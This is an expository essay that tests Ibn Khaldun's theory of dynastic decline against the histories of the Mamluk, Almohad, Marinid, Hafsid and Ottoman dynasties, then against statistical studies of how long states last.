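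The argument also seems to conflict with his account of how a ruler demoralises his kinsmen by excluding them. The difference is probably distance, since relatives at court live on allowances under the ruler's supervision, while those in the provinces still have to feed and defend themselves. A ruler who wanted his people to stay strong would have to leave many of them poor, armed and beyond his control, and they would be best placed to overthrow his family.

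### Soldiers bought as boys

A ruler can also recruit hardy men who are not related to him. The Almohads in Tunisia did this when their own people had grown used to luxury, filling their armies with Arabs and Zanata Berbers. Ibn Khaldun writes that the dynasty gained "another, new life, unaffected by senility", even though he calls senility an incurable disease.

His other example is the Mamluk sultanate, which ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. *Mamluk* means "one owned", and in a military context it meant a slave trained as a soldier. The sultans bought boys from outside the Muslim world, converted them to Islam and eventually freed them. At first most of the boys were Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and later most were Circassians from the Caucasus. Ibn Khaldun says that new arrivals were keener to fight and endured hardship better than the sons of earlier mamluks,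 who had grown up in the comfort of the ruling class.

Ibn Khaldun praised the Mamluk system in the *Kitab al-Ibar*, in a passage that Petry reproduces in *The Mamluk Sultanate*. He says the Abbasid caliphate had drowned in luxury and the Mongols had overthrown it, so God rescued Islam by sending it Turks. Merchants brought them to Egypt in batches, and government buyers bid more than the recruits were worth. In the barracks, the recruits studied the Qur'an and then trained with bow, sword and lance. Once they were ready to die for their masters, the masters doubled their pay. Some rose to high office, and a few became sultan. In his account, they kept their nomadic virtues because they had come to Islam without passing through city life, and new recruits kept replacing the old.

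Ibn Khaldun's theory suggests three reasons why this might work. Every group of recruits had known hardship, as a founding generation does. They grew up together in barracks, and he had said that growing up together produces the same bond as kinship. And unlike an heir, a boy who arrived with nothing and might become sultan had something to strive for. But the system did nothing about rising costs, and it may have made them worse, since buyers overpaid and masters doubled wages.

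The Israeli historian David Ayalon did much to shape the modern understanding of this system, and Amitai (1999), in *David Ayalon, 1914-1998*, calls his studies of military slavery seminal. Ayalon thought that the sultanate rested on a mamluk's loyalty to his master, on solidarity among mamluks who had served the same master, and on a "one generation nobility" whose members did not pass rank or property to their sons. If he was right, the Mamluks had found a way around the decline Ibn Khaldun described, because power did not pass to sons who had been spoiled by growing up with it.

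### What happened to the sons

Yosef (2012), in *Ethnic Groups, Social Relationships and Dynasty in the Mamluk Sultanate (1250-1517)*, disputes that account. He used chronicles and biographical dictionaries to build a database of the social ties of sultans and amirs, the senior officers. He found that sons had a recognised claim to their fathers' allowances, land grants, rank and office, unless they were still minors when their fathers died. Contemporaries thought that a son inherited his father's qualities or acquired them through a good education. No sultan boasted of having been a slave, and several claimed noble birth.

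The throne itself was hereditary for about a century. Qalawun, a former mamluk, became sultan in 1279, and he and his descendants ruled until 1382, except for about five years in total when three of his mamluks held the throne. The last of the three fell in 1310, and for more than seventy years before Ibn Khaldun reached Egypt, every sultan had been born into the royal family. Ibn Khaldun's praise therefore describes how the army renewed itself far better than how Egypt chose its rulers.

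One of these heirs, Qalawun's son al-Nasir Muhammad, does not fit the theory well. In the theory, a founder's son learns by watching his father, but al-Nasir Muhammad can have seen very little, since he was five when his father's reign ended. He first became sultan at eight, lost the throne twice, regained it in 1310 and held it for another 31 years. Perhaps he learned from losing the throne what he had not learned from his father.

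After him, from 1341 to 1382, the political elite tended to turn to Qalawun's family for a sultan, according to *Is anyone my guardian . . . ?* (Van Steenbergen, 2007), which calls this a "dynastic reflex". The paper examines how old these sultans were when they took the throne, and rejects the view that most of them were weak minors filling a gap. Their reputation as children whom the amirs put up and took down does fit his son Hasan, whom the amirs made sultan at twelve, removed four years later when he tried to govern, and restored in 1354.

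Heredity weakened after 1382, under the Circassian sultans. Yosef attributes this to recurring plague and to Circassian mamluks having children late, rather than to any rule against sons succeeding their fathers. In a related article, *Mamluks and Their Relatives in the Period of the Mamluk Sultanate* (2012), he calculates that Circassian sultans usually started families after the age of 45, while Turkish sultans had usually done so at around 35. Few Circassian sultans therefore left a son old enough to succeed them. His figures for amirs fit the same pattern but are weaker, because they cover only a few dozen men.

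The mamluks found other ways to promote their families. The sultans Barqūq, Barsbay and Qaytbay each brought many relatives to Egypt and made them amirs. Ayalon himself noted that relatives who arrived in the later fifteenth century became amirs without any military training, which defeated the purpose of recruiting men for their toughness. After Qaytbay's death in 1496, the next three sultans were the son, brother and husband of Aslbay, who had been Qaytbay's concubine.

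The sultanate lasted 267 years, more than twice Ibn Khaldun's limit, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to recruitment. He had already said that Egypt was easy to rule because it had few tribes. The Turkish period, before 1382, lasted 132 years, and sons often inherited the throne. The Circassian period, when sons rarely kept it, lasted 135. The comparison is rough, because the first period ended in a takeover by other mamluks and the second in conquest by the Ottomans, who also used slave soldiers but kept a single family on the throne. Still, the sultanate did not clearly last longer when lasting inheritance became rare. It more likely endured because it bought new soldiers throughout both periods.

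The sultanate's ruling group remained divided despite its fresh recruits. A mamluk was loyal to his master and to the men who had served with him, so a new sultan inherited an army that was loyal to someone else. He had reason to promote his own men over his predecessor's, who then had reason to stop him. Each household of mamluks could have all the asabiyyah that Ibn Khaldun admired and use it against the others. Amirs and soldiers repeatedly deposed sultans, and the throne changed hands three times in 1467 and 1468.

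### When the recruits take over

Ibn Khaldun knew that outsiders were a risky remedy. He treats a ruler's promotion of clients over his own people as a sign of the dynasty's coming destruction, and a ruler may promote hardy recruits in the same way. They help him as long as they remain soldiers, but they may realise that he cannot do without them.

The Abbasids' Turkish soldiers are the standard example. By the ninth century, the caliphs could no longer count on the descendants of the Arab conquerors. Al-Mu'tasim, who reigned from 833 to 842, made much greater use of Turkish slaves, who in theory owed everything to their owner. Petry attributes the failure of this theory to the soldiers' isolation. Rulers kept such soldiers apart from civilians to prevent divided loyalties, but the soldiers came to despise and fear civilians. They saw themselves as a privileged caste, entitled to a large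 share of the revenue in return for protection. In 861, Turkish officers murdered al-Mu'tasim's son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Later caliphs often kept the title while their soldiers governed, a condition that Ibn Khaldun counts among the nearly incurable diseases of a dynasty.

The Mamluk sultanate began with a takeover of this kind. Al-Salih Ayyub, the last effective sultan of Saladin's dynasty in Egypt, distrusted his relatives and the factions in his army, so he imported about a thousand Turkish slaves as a bodyguard. He died in 1249, during a French invasion that his mamluks helped to defeat. His son Turan Shah arrived to claim the throne and planned to replace his father's officers with his own, but his father's officers killed him in May 1250.

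Al-Salih's purchase was therefore a disaster for his family, although it gave Egypt a capable army for generations. Ibn Khaldun's praise is easier to understand because in the *Kitab al-Ibar* he is concerned with the defence of Islam, and he cared little which family provided it. A ruler who wants his descendants to keep power has much less reason to praise it.

Slave armies may have made individual rulers less secure as well. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long monarchs stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later lasted longer than Muslim sultans. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, they argued that European kings had to bargain with the local lords who supplied their troops, while sultans with imported soldiers could ignore local notables. Europe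 and the Islamic world differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that slave soldiers caused the shorter reigns. It does fit Egypt, where most sultans were much less secure than the state itself.

### A law or a tendency?

Some of Ibn Khaldun's exceptions let a dynasty survive after its ruling group has lost its cohesion, while others preserve that cohesion or replace it.

| Condition | What happens to cohesion | What an observer could check beforehand |
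|---|---|---|
| Habitual obedience | The rulers lose it, but subjects still submit | Whether anyone disputes the family's right to rule |
| Weak rivals | The rulers lose it, but nobody nearby has more | The strength of neighbours and local tribes |
| Large founding group | It starts stronger, and collapse takes longer | The number of founders and provinces |
| Unspoiled branch | Distant relatives still have it | Whether those relatives live hard and carry arms |
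| Outside recruits | The recruits have it, and may use it for themselves | Where the soldiers come from |

Ibn Khaldun allows so many exceptions that almost any long-lived dynasty will qualify for at least one. The Abbasids had obedient subjects, a large founding group and imported troops, so their five centuries do not count against his theory. But if he can explain every long dynasty after the event, his figure of 120 years is little use for prediction. To forecast how long a dynasty will last, we would need to know how many years each condition adds, which he never says.

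Some of his other statements are harder to test because no observation could contradict them. He says that a dying dynasty often shows a burst of strength, like a wick that flares up before it goes out. Any revival then fits the theory, whether it fails or lasts, because a lasting one can be called a longer flare. He also says that a ruler who reorganises a shrinking state is "in a way the builder of a new dynasty", which would let a defender of the theory restart the count of generations whenever a dynasty recovered.

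Without those escapes, the theory is that a ruling group tends to lose its cohesion over a few generations in power, and that how soon it then falls depends on its subjects, neighbours and soldiers. Historians can test the loss of cohesion separately from the fall by looking at who fought for a dynasty and whether its founders' descendants still supported one another. It would be strong evidence against the theory if a small group had conquered a country full of armed tribes, hired no outsiders, and still had its own kinsmen willing to die for it six generations later.

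## Do the histories of real dynasties fit the pattern?

Of the four North African dynasties that Ibn Khaldun knew best, the Almoravids and Almohads lasted about as long as his theory allows, and the Marinids and Hafsids lasted much longer. The first two are weak evidence for the theory because he drew on their histories when he developed it. The Marinids and Hafsids are a fairer test because they were still in power when he wrote. The Ottomans, who ruled for some six centuries, are the hardest case for his theory to explain.

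### Four North African dynasties

Alatas (2020), in *The Contemporary Significance of Ibn Khaldun for Decolonial Sociology*, dates the Almoravids from 1053. The other starting dates below are the years in which the Almohads took Marrakesh, the Marinids took Fez and the Hafsids broke away in Tunis.

| Dynasty | Dates | Years | Generations of rulers | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almoravids | 1053–1147 | 94 | 3 or 4 | Almohad conquest |
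| Almohads | 1147–1269 | 122 | 5 | Civil wars, then Marinid conquest |
| Marinids | 1248–1465 | 217 | About 7 | A revolt in Fez |
| Hafsids | 1229–1574 | 345 | More than 10 | Ottoman conquest |

Ibn Khaldun had some reason to doubt his limit of 120 years. When he drafted the *Muqaddimah* in 1377, the Marinids had held Fez for 129 years, and the Hafsids had ruled from Tunis, with interruptions, for 148.

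The Almoravids come closest to the decline Ibn Khaldun described. Yusuf ibn Tashfin, who built most of their empire, died in 1106. His son Ali reigned until 1143, and the Almohads killed Ali's son Ishaq when they took Marrakesh in 1147. Buresi (2017), in *The story of the Almohads in the Kingdom of Fez*, traces the dynasty's weakness to defeats in Spain, where it lost Zaragoza in 1118, and to the extra taxes Ali raised to pay for the war. This fits Ibn Khaldun's claim that dynasties run short of money for their soldiers, but here the shortage came from fighting rather than luxury. The Almoravids also had allies among the jurists and in the towns, and the Almohads needed more than twenty years to defeat them.

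The Marinids did best in the third generation, which should have been helpless according to Ibn Khaldun's theory. Abu al-Hasan, a grandson of the sultan who took Marrakesh in 1269, captured Tlemcen in 1337 and Tunis ten years later, briefly reuniting the lands the Almohads had ruled. A revolt by Arab tribes then drove him out of Tunisia. In 1358 a vizier had Abu al-Hasan's son Abu Inan strangled, and after that viziers often decided who would be sultan. Abd al-Aziz, another son of Abu al-Hasan, had one of these viziers killed and restored the dynasty's authority for a few years before he died in 1372. From 1420, a family of viziers called the Wattasids governed for Abd al-Haqq II, who had become sultan at the age of one. He turned on them in 1458, and rebels in Fez killed him in 1465.

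Whether the Marinids fit the theory depends on what counts as their end. They lasted 110 years from the capture of Fez to the murder of Abu Inan, which is close to Ibn Khaldun's figure. If we count to the death of the last sultan, they lasted almost twice as long as he allowed. A defender of the theory could say that they were senile for the last century but nobody strong enough attacked them. However, the ruler of Tlemcen did capture Fez in 1423 and put his own candidate on the throne, and the Marinids survived partly because the Hafsids defeated him the next year.

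The Hafsids descended from a chief of the Hintata, one of the Masmuda tribes that had founded the Almohad movement. They ruled Tunisia as Almohad governors until 1229, when they broke with a caliph who had renounced the movement's doctrine. They look like one of Ibn Khaldun's unspoiled branches. If they are, the Almohad ruling group lasted 427 years, from 1147 to 1574, although its first ruling family lasted only 122. Ibn Khaldun never gives a firm rule for choosing between these counts. Hafsid rule also ended when the Ottoman Empire beat Spain in a fight over Tunis with fleets and cannon, not when a fresh tribe overthrew the dynasty.

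### The Almohads, generation by generation

The Almohads are the best case for checking whether cohesion failed before or after defeat, because chroniclers recorded who held which post and who rebelled. The movement began in the Atlas Mountains in the 1120s under Ibn Tumart, a religious reformer whose followers called him the Mahdi, a divinely guided leader. After he died in 1130, his successor, Abd al-Mu'min, led the movement to victory over the Almoravids. Abd al-Mu'min belonged to the Kumya, who were not among the founding tribes.

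Abd al-Mu'min soon took power away from the men who had won it with him. According to Buresi, around 1155 he made his eldest son his heir and his other sons governors of the main provinces, at the expense of the shaykhs, the chiefs of the founding tribes. To placate them, he assigned a shaykh's son to each governor. He also promoted his own tribe, which had joined late, to the second rank of the Almohad hierarchy, and enlisted Arab tribes he had defeated in 1153. When Ibn Tumart's two brothers tried to raise a revolt in Marrakesh, Abd al-Mu'min had them killed.

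This is what Ibn Khaldun meant by a ruler excluding his group, and it happened about eight years after the conquest. It should have demoralised the shaykhs, yet Abd al-Mu'min then conquered Tunisia, and his successors held an empire from Tripoli to the Atlantic for another half-century. Perhaps the profits of conquest kept the shaykhs loyal, because even a reduced share of a growing empire was worth having.

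Abd al-Mu'min died in 1163. *The family conflict of the almohads over power* (Mohammed, 2026) describes how two of his sons, Yusuf and Abu Hafs, arranged for Yusuf to succeed him instead of the eldest, whom their father had dismissed for misconduct. A brother in Béjaïa withheld his allegiance for about a year and a half. Another brother, the governor of Cordoba, pretended to be ill when Yusuf's envoys arrived. Yusuf suspended his campaigns in Spain and waited until 1165 to call himself Commander of the Faithful, but he won his brothers over without a war. Buresi suggests that the memory of their father held the brothers together, as Ibn Khaldun would have expected of a second generation.

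In the third generation, a defeat set off the plotting. Yusuf's son al-Mansur became caliph in 1184. In 1187 the Banu Ghaniya, a family that had served the Almoravids, beat his army in Tunisia, and some of his relatives concluded that he would not hold on to power. His brother al-Rashid, the governor of Murcia, made a secret alliance with the king of Castile. His uncle Sulayman tried to recruit the Sanhaja tribes near Marrakesh, but they would not commit. Al-Mansur won the next battle and had both men beheaded. He later executed another brother, Abu Yahya, who had told the notables of Muslim Spain that the caliph, then seriously ill, would be dead within a day or so. Al-Mansur sent his remaining relatives away barefoot and bareheaded, and the family gave him no more trouble.

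His son al-Nasir led the fourth generation. In 1212 the kings of Castile, Aragon and Navarre destroyed his army at Las Navas de Tolosa, in southern Spain. Mohammed says that al-Nasir gave himself up to pleasure after this defeat, whereas Ibn Khaldun's theory would suggest that he did so before it. He died the following year, and some chroniclers thought his ministers had poisoned him.

Al-Nasir's son al-Mustansir does resemble the spoiled heir of the theory. He became caliph as a boy, with chroniclers putting his age anywhere from ten to sixteen, and his uncles and the shaykhs governed for him. He almost never left Marrakesh, although earlier caliphs had spent their reigns travelling with their armies. He collected animals, and according to one account, a cow gored him to death in 1224. He left no son to succeed him.

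His relatives then destroyed the empire by fighting over it. The shaykhs in Marrakesh chose a great-uncle in his sixties who did not want the job. The old man's nephew al-Adil claimed the title in Murcia and promised the shaykhs money and offices, so they deposed the old man, and some of them killed him. Al-Adil's cousin rebelled in Spain with help from Castile. Al-Adil's brother al-Ma'mun declared himself caliph in 1227, and the shaykhs killed al-Adil. They accepted al-Ma'mun, then changed their minds and chose his teenage nephew instead. Al-Ma'mun gave the king of Castile ten fortresses and permission to build a church in Marrakesh in exchange for troops, then crossed to Morocco and took the city.

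In 1229 al-Ma'mun renounced the doctrine that Ibn Tumart had been sinless, and he massacred many of the shaykhs. The Hafsids broke away, and Castile took Cordoba in 1236 and Seville in 1248. By then the Almohads controlled little beyond the Marrakesh region. The last caliph, Abu Dabbus, seized the capital in 1266 with 3,000 Marinid horsemen, after promising their sultan half the spoils. He broke the promise, and the sultan's army killed him in 1269.

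The founding tribes were excluded 57 years before the great defeat of 1212, and open war broke out within the family twelve years after it. The early exclusion supports Ibn Khaldun, but his theory does not explain why it did so little visible damage for two generations. The defeat did not bring down the dynasty at once either. The collapse began when a caliph died without an heir, and a healthy son might have delayed it by decades.

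The people who brought about the collapse also differ from those in the theory. Ibn Khaldun's third generation is timid and no longer presses its claims. The Almohad princes of the 1220s raised armies, crossed the sea and fought one another for a throne, and the shaykhs deposed three caliphs in three years. But they were unwilling to defend one another, so the Almohads seem to have lost their solidarity without losing their toughness.

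Buresi and Mohammed disagree about when conflict within the Almohad family became a problem. Buresi thinks hereditary succession worked without much friction until 1224, with power passing from father to son four times. Mohammed calls the family's feuds a structural cause of the fall and traces them to the 1150s. The executions under al-Mansur show that the successions were less smooth than Buresi implies. But Mohammed does not compare the Almohads with families, such as the Ottomans, that feuded just as violently and stayed in power.

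### Six centuries of Ottomans

The Ottoman dynasty began roughly as Ibn Khaldun said a dynasty should. Its founder, Osman, led a band of frontier fighters in north-western Anatolia, the Asian part of modern Turkey. But the family ruled from about 1299 until 1922, more than five times as long as Ibn Khaldun's limit.

Ottoman writers thought that Ibn Khaldun had described their empire. Alatas says that they searched the *Muqaddimah* for the causes of what they took to be the empire's decline, and for support in their political arguments. In the 1650s the scholar Katib Çelebi compared the state to an ageing body whose life could be prolonged by good treatment. Half a century later, the court historian Mustafa Naima began his chronicle with Ibn Khaldun's five stages and placed the empire in the fourth, the stage of contentment that comes before the final breakdown. Naima used this to defend the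 peace of 1699, in which the Ottomans gave up most of Hungary after failing to take Vienna in 1683 and losing the war that followed. He argued that a state at this stage needed time to recover.

Neither writer kept the whole theory. The dynasty was already about 400 years old in Naima's day, so he could use the stages only by ignoring the 120-year lifespan. Both men also hoped that decline could be treated, though Ibn Khaldun had said it could not. Interest in Ibn Khaldun continued. In the eighteenth century, Pirizade Mehmed Sahib translated the first five of the six chapters of Ibn Khaldun's book into Turkish (Balássy and Sziládi, 2026, *Ibn Khaldún és a hatalom ciklikus természete*). According to Ahmed (2025), in *Recontextualizing Ibn Khaldun*, the theory provided the background to some important Ottoman reforms. The empire lasted for more than two centuries after Naima's diagnosis.

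Modern explanations of this durability start with the people who served the sultans. From the late fourteenth century, Ottoman officials took Christian boys from Balkan villages, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. The best known of these recruits were the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. Like the Mamluks, they came from outside the ruling group, but the Ottomans did not let them take the throne. Janissaries deposed several sultans and killed some of them, but each time the new sultan was another member of Osman's family.

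The rules of succession mattered at least as much. An Almohad caliph's sons had roughly equal claims to his position, and he gave them provinces from which to pursue those claims. Ottoman princes also governed provinces and fought one another when their father died, but the winner then killed his brothers, which left no rival branches to divide the empire. Mehmed III had nineteen of his brothers strangled in 1595. In the seventeenth century, the family began confining its princes to the palace instead of killing them, and the throne usually went to the oldest male. Sultans also had most of their children with enslaved concubines, so no family of in-laws could claim a share of power.

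According to Ibn Khaldun's theory, the later arrangement should have been disastrous, because a prince who had spent decades in a few rooms of the palace had no experience of war or government and knew his ancestors' struggles only from stories. Many historians used to think it was disastrous. In the account Bernard Lewis made famous in 1958, the first ten sultans were able men, and the empire declined steadily after the tenth, Suleiman the Magnificent, died in 1566.

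Specialists have since abandoned this decline thesis. It relied heavily on advice books by Ottoman officials, some of whom had personal reasons to complain. Mustafa Ali, one of the gloomiest, had failed to get the promotions he wanted. Writers were already complaining about the times under Suleiman, so their complaints are poor evidence that things got worse after him. The thesis also blamed janissaries for going soft once they married and opened shops, but janissaries had been trading since the fifteenth century with no obvious harm to their discipline. By the 1690s, infantry made up 50 to 60 per cent of the Ottoman army, about the same share as in the Habsburg army. The historian Gábor Ágoston found that Ottoman weapons were roughly as good as European ones for most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The army fell clearly behind only in the 1760s, after a long peace on the empire's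 western frontier during which its rivals had learned from the Seven Years' War.

Historians have also reinterpreted some changes that once looked like decay. Linda Darling's work on the bureaucracy suggests that trained officials kept the state stable whatever the sultan was like. Leslie Peirce showed that royal mothers and princesses, whose influence earlier writers had treated as a symptom of weakness, helped to hold the dynasty together in unstable periods. Ariel Salzmann argued that the rise of local notables in the eighteenth century was a workable way to govern the provinces. The Ottomans did suffer defeats and lose territory, but we can't read their history after 1566 as one continuous decline.

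The revision weakens the case for Ibn Khaldun's theory because it removes most of the decline that the theory seemed to explain. It also makes the Ottoman writers who agreed with him less useful as evidence. Naima had learned from the *Muqaddimah* what a declining state should look like, so his judgment that his own state fit that description does not independently confirm the theory.

A defender could reply that the Ottomans did lose their original cohesion. The descendants of Osman's companions had lost most of their influence by the later fifteenth century, when sultans preferred recruits of slave origin. Ibn Khaldun predicted this shift, and habitual obedience could explain why the family stayed on the throne. But he thought such a dynasty was slowly dying, and the Ottomans made some of their greatest conquests after sidelining the founding group. They took Egypt from the Mamluks in 1517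 and most of Hungary in the decades that followed. They seem to have replaced the group's solidarity with paid troops, officials and a family whose right to rule was undisputed.

In Balássy and Sziládi's more sympathetic reading, law and institutions preserve a dynasty's power and eventually hide the weakness of its solidarity. This fits the late Marinids well, whose sultans kept the title while viziers governed. It is less convincing for the Ottomans, because if institutions can collect taxes and win wars for several centuries after the founding group has gone, they are supporting the state themselves.

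### What modern scholars make of the theory

The anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who did fieldwork among Berbers in the High Atlas, thought the theory was right about the tribal Maghrib. Governments there could not disarm the mountain and desert tribes, and tribes that had to defend themselves stayed cohesive, so every dynasty had a possible replacement nearby. In *Muslim Society* (1981), he treated the Ottomans as the great exception. He compared their slave officials to the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, whom the state separates from family and property so they will serve only the state.

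Gellner nevertheless went on to use the cycle as a general model of Muslim societies. The sociologist Sami Zubaida objects in *Ernest Gellner's Sociology of Islam* that Gellner concedes exceptions such as the Ottomans and then forgets them. The complaint is fair, because the Ottomans ruled much of the Muslim world for centuries. Zubaida also doubts that "Islam" is a coherent unit for sociology. Gellner's own explanation supports this doubt, since it depends on armed tribes and weak governments, which some Muslim countries had and others did not.

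The French geographer Yves Lacoste also limited the theory to a particular kind of society, but for different reasons. In a 1966 Marxist study, he argued that Ibn Khaldun had explained why North Africa's states kept failing to develop. A tribal chief needed the support of followers who regarded themselves as nearly his equals, and he lost it when he used his power to enrich himself. There was no strong merchant class to build a different kind of state, so another chief repeated the process. On this reading, the repetition comes from the region's social structure, and a society with other classes could escape it. That would explain the Ottomans more easily than a universal law of ageing does, but it also means that the theory's success in North Africa is little evidence that it holds elsewhere.

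The Syrian historian Aziz al-Azmeh thinks it is a mistake to read Ibn Khaldun as a modern sociologist. In work published in the early 1980s, he argued that the *Muqaddimah* belongs to the Arabic historical writing and Aristotelian philosophy of its time. Its subject is the dynasty, and asabiyyah gets its meaning from the book's account of how dynasties come to exist. Using the term as a general measure of social cohesion therefore changes the concept.

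Robert Irwin reaches a similar view in *Ibn Khaldun: An Intellectual Biography* (2018). Modern writers have compared Ibn Khaldun with Machiavelli, Hume, Hegel and Marx, and Irwin thinks these comparisons make him seem far more modern than he was. Irwin describes Ibn Khaldun as a devout Muslim who took divination seriously and lived among the ruins of greater states, in a region that plague had depopulated.

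Al-Azmeh and Irwin are probably right about what Ibn Khaldun meant, but this does not settle whether ruling groups lose their cohesion. Ibn Khaldun could have noticed something real for reasons that we no longer share. But anyone who uses the theory today has to define cohesion and find their own evidence that ruling groups lose it, because they cannot rely on Ibn Khaldun's authority for a claim he did not quite make.

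Alatas wants scholars to take up that work. He says many studies describe the theory or discuss its methods, but few apply it to actual history. In an early attempt, the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset used it in 1934 to explain why Melilla, a Spanish town on the Moroccan coast, had been cut off from the surrounding countryside for centuries. Alatas blames the neglect mainly on Eurocentrism, because courses and textbooks treat Marx, Weber and Durkheim as sources of general theory and Ibn Khaldun as a historical curiosity. He may well be right, but the difficulty of measuring asabiyyah must have discouraged some sociologists too.

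Ibn Khaldun often did not apply his theory to the dynasties he wrote about. Critics have long complained that the later volumes of his history do not use the theory set out in the first. Alatas replies that the theory determined how Ibn Khaldun arranged those volumes, and that it is unfair to judge him by the standards of modern historical sociology. But Alatas admits there are gaps, and gives the Ziyadids of Yemen as an example. After a few generations, a child inherited their throne, and Abyssinian or Nubian freedmen governed until the dynasty ended in the early eleventh century. This looks like clients taking over from a ruling group that had lost its cohesion. But Ibn Khaldun reports only the succession of rulers, and does not discuss how strong the family's asabiyyah had been or how it was lost, so the example can't show that his mechanism caused the takeover.

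Ahmed agrees that people cite the theory far more often than they use it. She thinks earlier studies have concentrated on the rise and fall of dynasties and mostly ignored what Ibn Khaldun says about leadership and about how power changes as it passes down the generations. She proposes rereading him within Islamic political thought, alongside earlier writers such as the theologian Ibn Taymiyyah. Her approach could reconcile al-Azmeh's caution with Alatas's ambition, because a historian who knew exactly what Ibn Khaldun claimed would know better what to test.

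### Is it only a moral commonplace?

Complaints that wealth makes people soft are much older than Ibn Khaldun. Roman historians blamed luxury for the troubles of the late Republic, and Chinese historians blamed depraved emperors for the fall of dynasties. Friedrich Engels described a cycle in Islamic history in which townspeople grow rich and lax, poor and strict Bedouins conquer them under a Mahdi, and the conquerors are just as lax a hundred years later. Alatas thinks that Engels may have known of the *Muqaddimah*, although Engels does not mention it. The idea may be widespread because people have observed the pattern or because they share a prejudice, and we can't tell which from its popularity.

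The Chinese dynastic cycle shows how such an idea can mislead historians. In the traditional account, a virtuous founder receives the Mandate of Heaven, Heaven's approval of his rule. The country prospers and its population grows. Later the court becomes corrupt, famine and rebellion follow, and Heaven transfers the mandate to a new founder. The American historian John K. Fairbank considered this account a serious obstacle to understanding China. He accepted the cycle only as a fairly superficial political pattern, and held that technology, the economy, society and culture kept developing beneath it. A historian who expects the same story each time may overlook what was new about each dynasty.

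The people who wrote the records also had a reason to describe dynasties as declining. From the Tang period onwards, the Chinese state sponsored official histories of earlier dynasties. A new dynasty could justify its mandate by portraying the last rulers of the old one as wicked.

North African history has the same problem. Mohammed takes much of the evidence for al-Mustansir's debauchery and idleness from Ibn Abi Zar, a chronicler who wrote in Fez under the Marinids, the dynasty that had overthrown the Almohads. The stories may be true, but a Marinid writer had good reason to repeat them. If Ibn Khaldun used similar chronicles to learn why the Almohads fell, some of the moral decline in his theory may come from Marinid propaganda.

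Fairbank's objection also applies to Ibn Khaldun in another way. The *Muqaddimah* assumes that fierce tribesmen can always defeat a comfortable state. That became less true once states had cannon and trained infantry, and no tribe without them could have taken Tunis in 1574.

Alatas argues that the theory describes states as they are, not as they should be, and that it explains the differences between nomads and townspeople by geography and the way they make a living. This is true of much of the theory. In the Chinese cycle, a dynasty falls because its rulers behave badly, so better behaviour might save it, whereas by Ibn Khaldun's account good behaviour would come too late to save a senile dynasty. China's Communist leaders still take the Chinese view, and Xi Jinping has called for "self-revolution", a continual purging of corruption, to escape the cycle.

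The answer works less well for what Ibn Khaldun says about luxury and character, which is a moral judgement as well as a causal claim. Historians can rarely check this part of the theory, because they depend on what hostile or disappointed writers said about people's characters. Exclusion and pay are much easier to check. When Abd al-Mu'min replaced the shaykhs with his sons, he left a list of governors that shows the exclusion, whatever his descendants' characters were.

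## Do statistics and mathematical models support a life span for dynasties?

A writer can pick individual dynasties to suit a theory, so researchers have also measured how long hundreds of states lasted. Their results give Ibn Khaldun limited support. In the largest study, the risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. In other collections of empires, age made no difference to the risk. None of these studies found a limit at around 120 years. Mathematical models show that a state could rise and then fall because success destroyed its cohesion, but not that real states fell for that reason.

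### What ageing would look like

The natural way to test for ageing is to look at the hazard rate, the chance that something that has reached a given age will end in the next short period. In humans, this rate roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If dynasties age, their hazard rate should rise too. With a constant rate, a dynasty that has ruled for 200 years is no more likely to fall next year than one that has ruled for 20.

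With a constant hazard, lifetimes follow an exponential curve. The share of dynasties that survive past *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean lifetime. If the mean is 300 years, about one dynasty in 300 falls each year, 67 per cent last past 120 years and 45 per cent last past 240. A dynasty that has already lasted 120 years also has a 67 per cent chance of lasting another 120, because its risk of falling does not depend on its age.

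Ibn Khaldun's account implies that a dynasty's risk of falling is low under the founders and their children, then rises steeply as the third generation takes over. He gave no probabilities, so the last column of this table is invented. It assumes that the risk doubles every twenty years and that a tenth of dynasties outlive his limit.

| Years since founding | Constant hazard, mean 300 years | Constant hazard, mean 120 years | Hazard doubles every 20 years |
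|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88% survive | 72% | 90% |
| 80 | 77% | 51% | 58% |
| 120 | 67% | 37% | 10% |
| 160 | 59% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 240 | 45% | 14% | practically none |

The dynasties in the middle column last 120 years on average, as Ibn Khaldun said, but their risk of falling does not rise with age, and one in seven reaches twice his limit. An average of 120 years would therefore not confirm his theory. The test is how widely the lifetimes spread around the average. Human lifetimes in a rich country cluster in old age, whereas exponential lifetimes like these are so scattered that their standard deviation equals their mean.

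### Hundreds of states and empires

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then stabilised. Luke Kemp, one of the team, describes the datasets in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The main one, MOROS, contained 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. The team repeated the analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain, and got a similar result.

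Ibn Khaldun would have expected the early rise in risk, but it lasts too long, because by his reckoning few dynasties should survive to be 200. The levelling off fits his theory even less well, because a senile dynasty should be in more danger every year. He said that subjects eventually obey an old dynasty out of habit, which might stop the risk from rising further. But he thought habit made a dynasty safer than before, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk stayed high.

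Stefano Ciliberti reached a different conclusion in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), which analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their life spans were consistent with an exponential curve. They lasted 298 years on average, with a standard deviation of 310 years, and in an exponential curve these two figures are equal. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential curve with that mean. Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the curve. The p-value was 0.71, meaning that if life spans were exponential, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 71 per cent of the time.

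Ciliberti notes that a high p-value does not prove that the lifetimes are exponential. He also set the curve's mean from the same data he was testing, which made the fit look slightly better. A test of this kind can easily miss a modest rise in risk during the early years. His result is still strong evidence against a sharp limit at 120 years, since at least half of his empires lasted more than two centuries.

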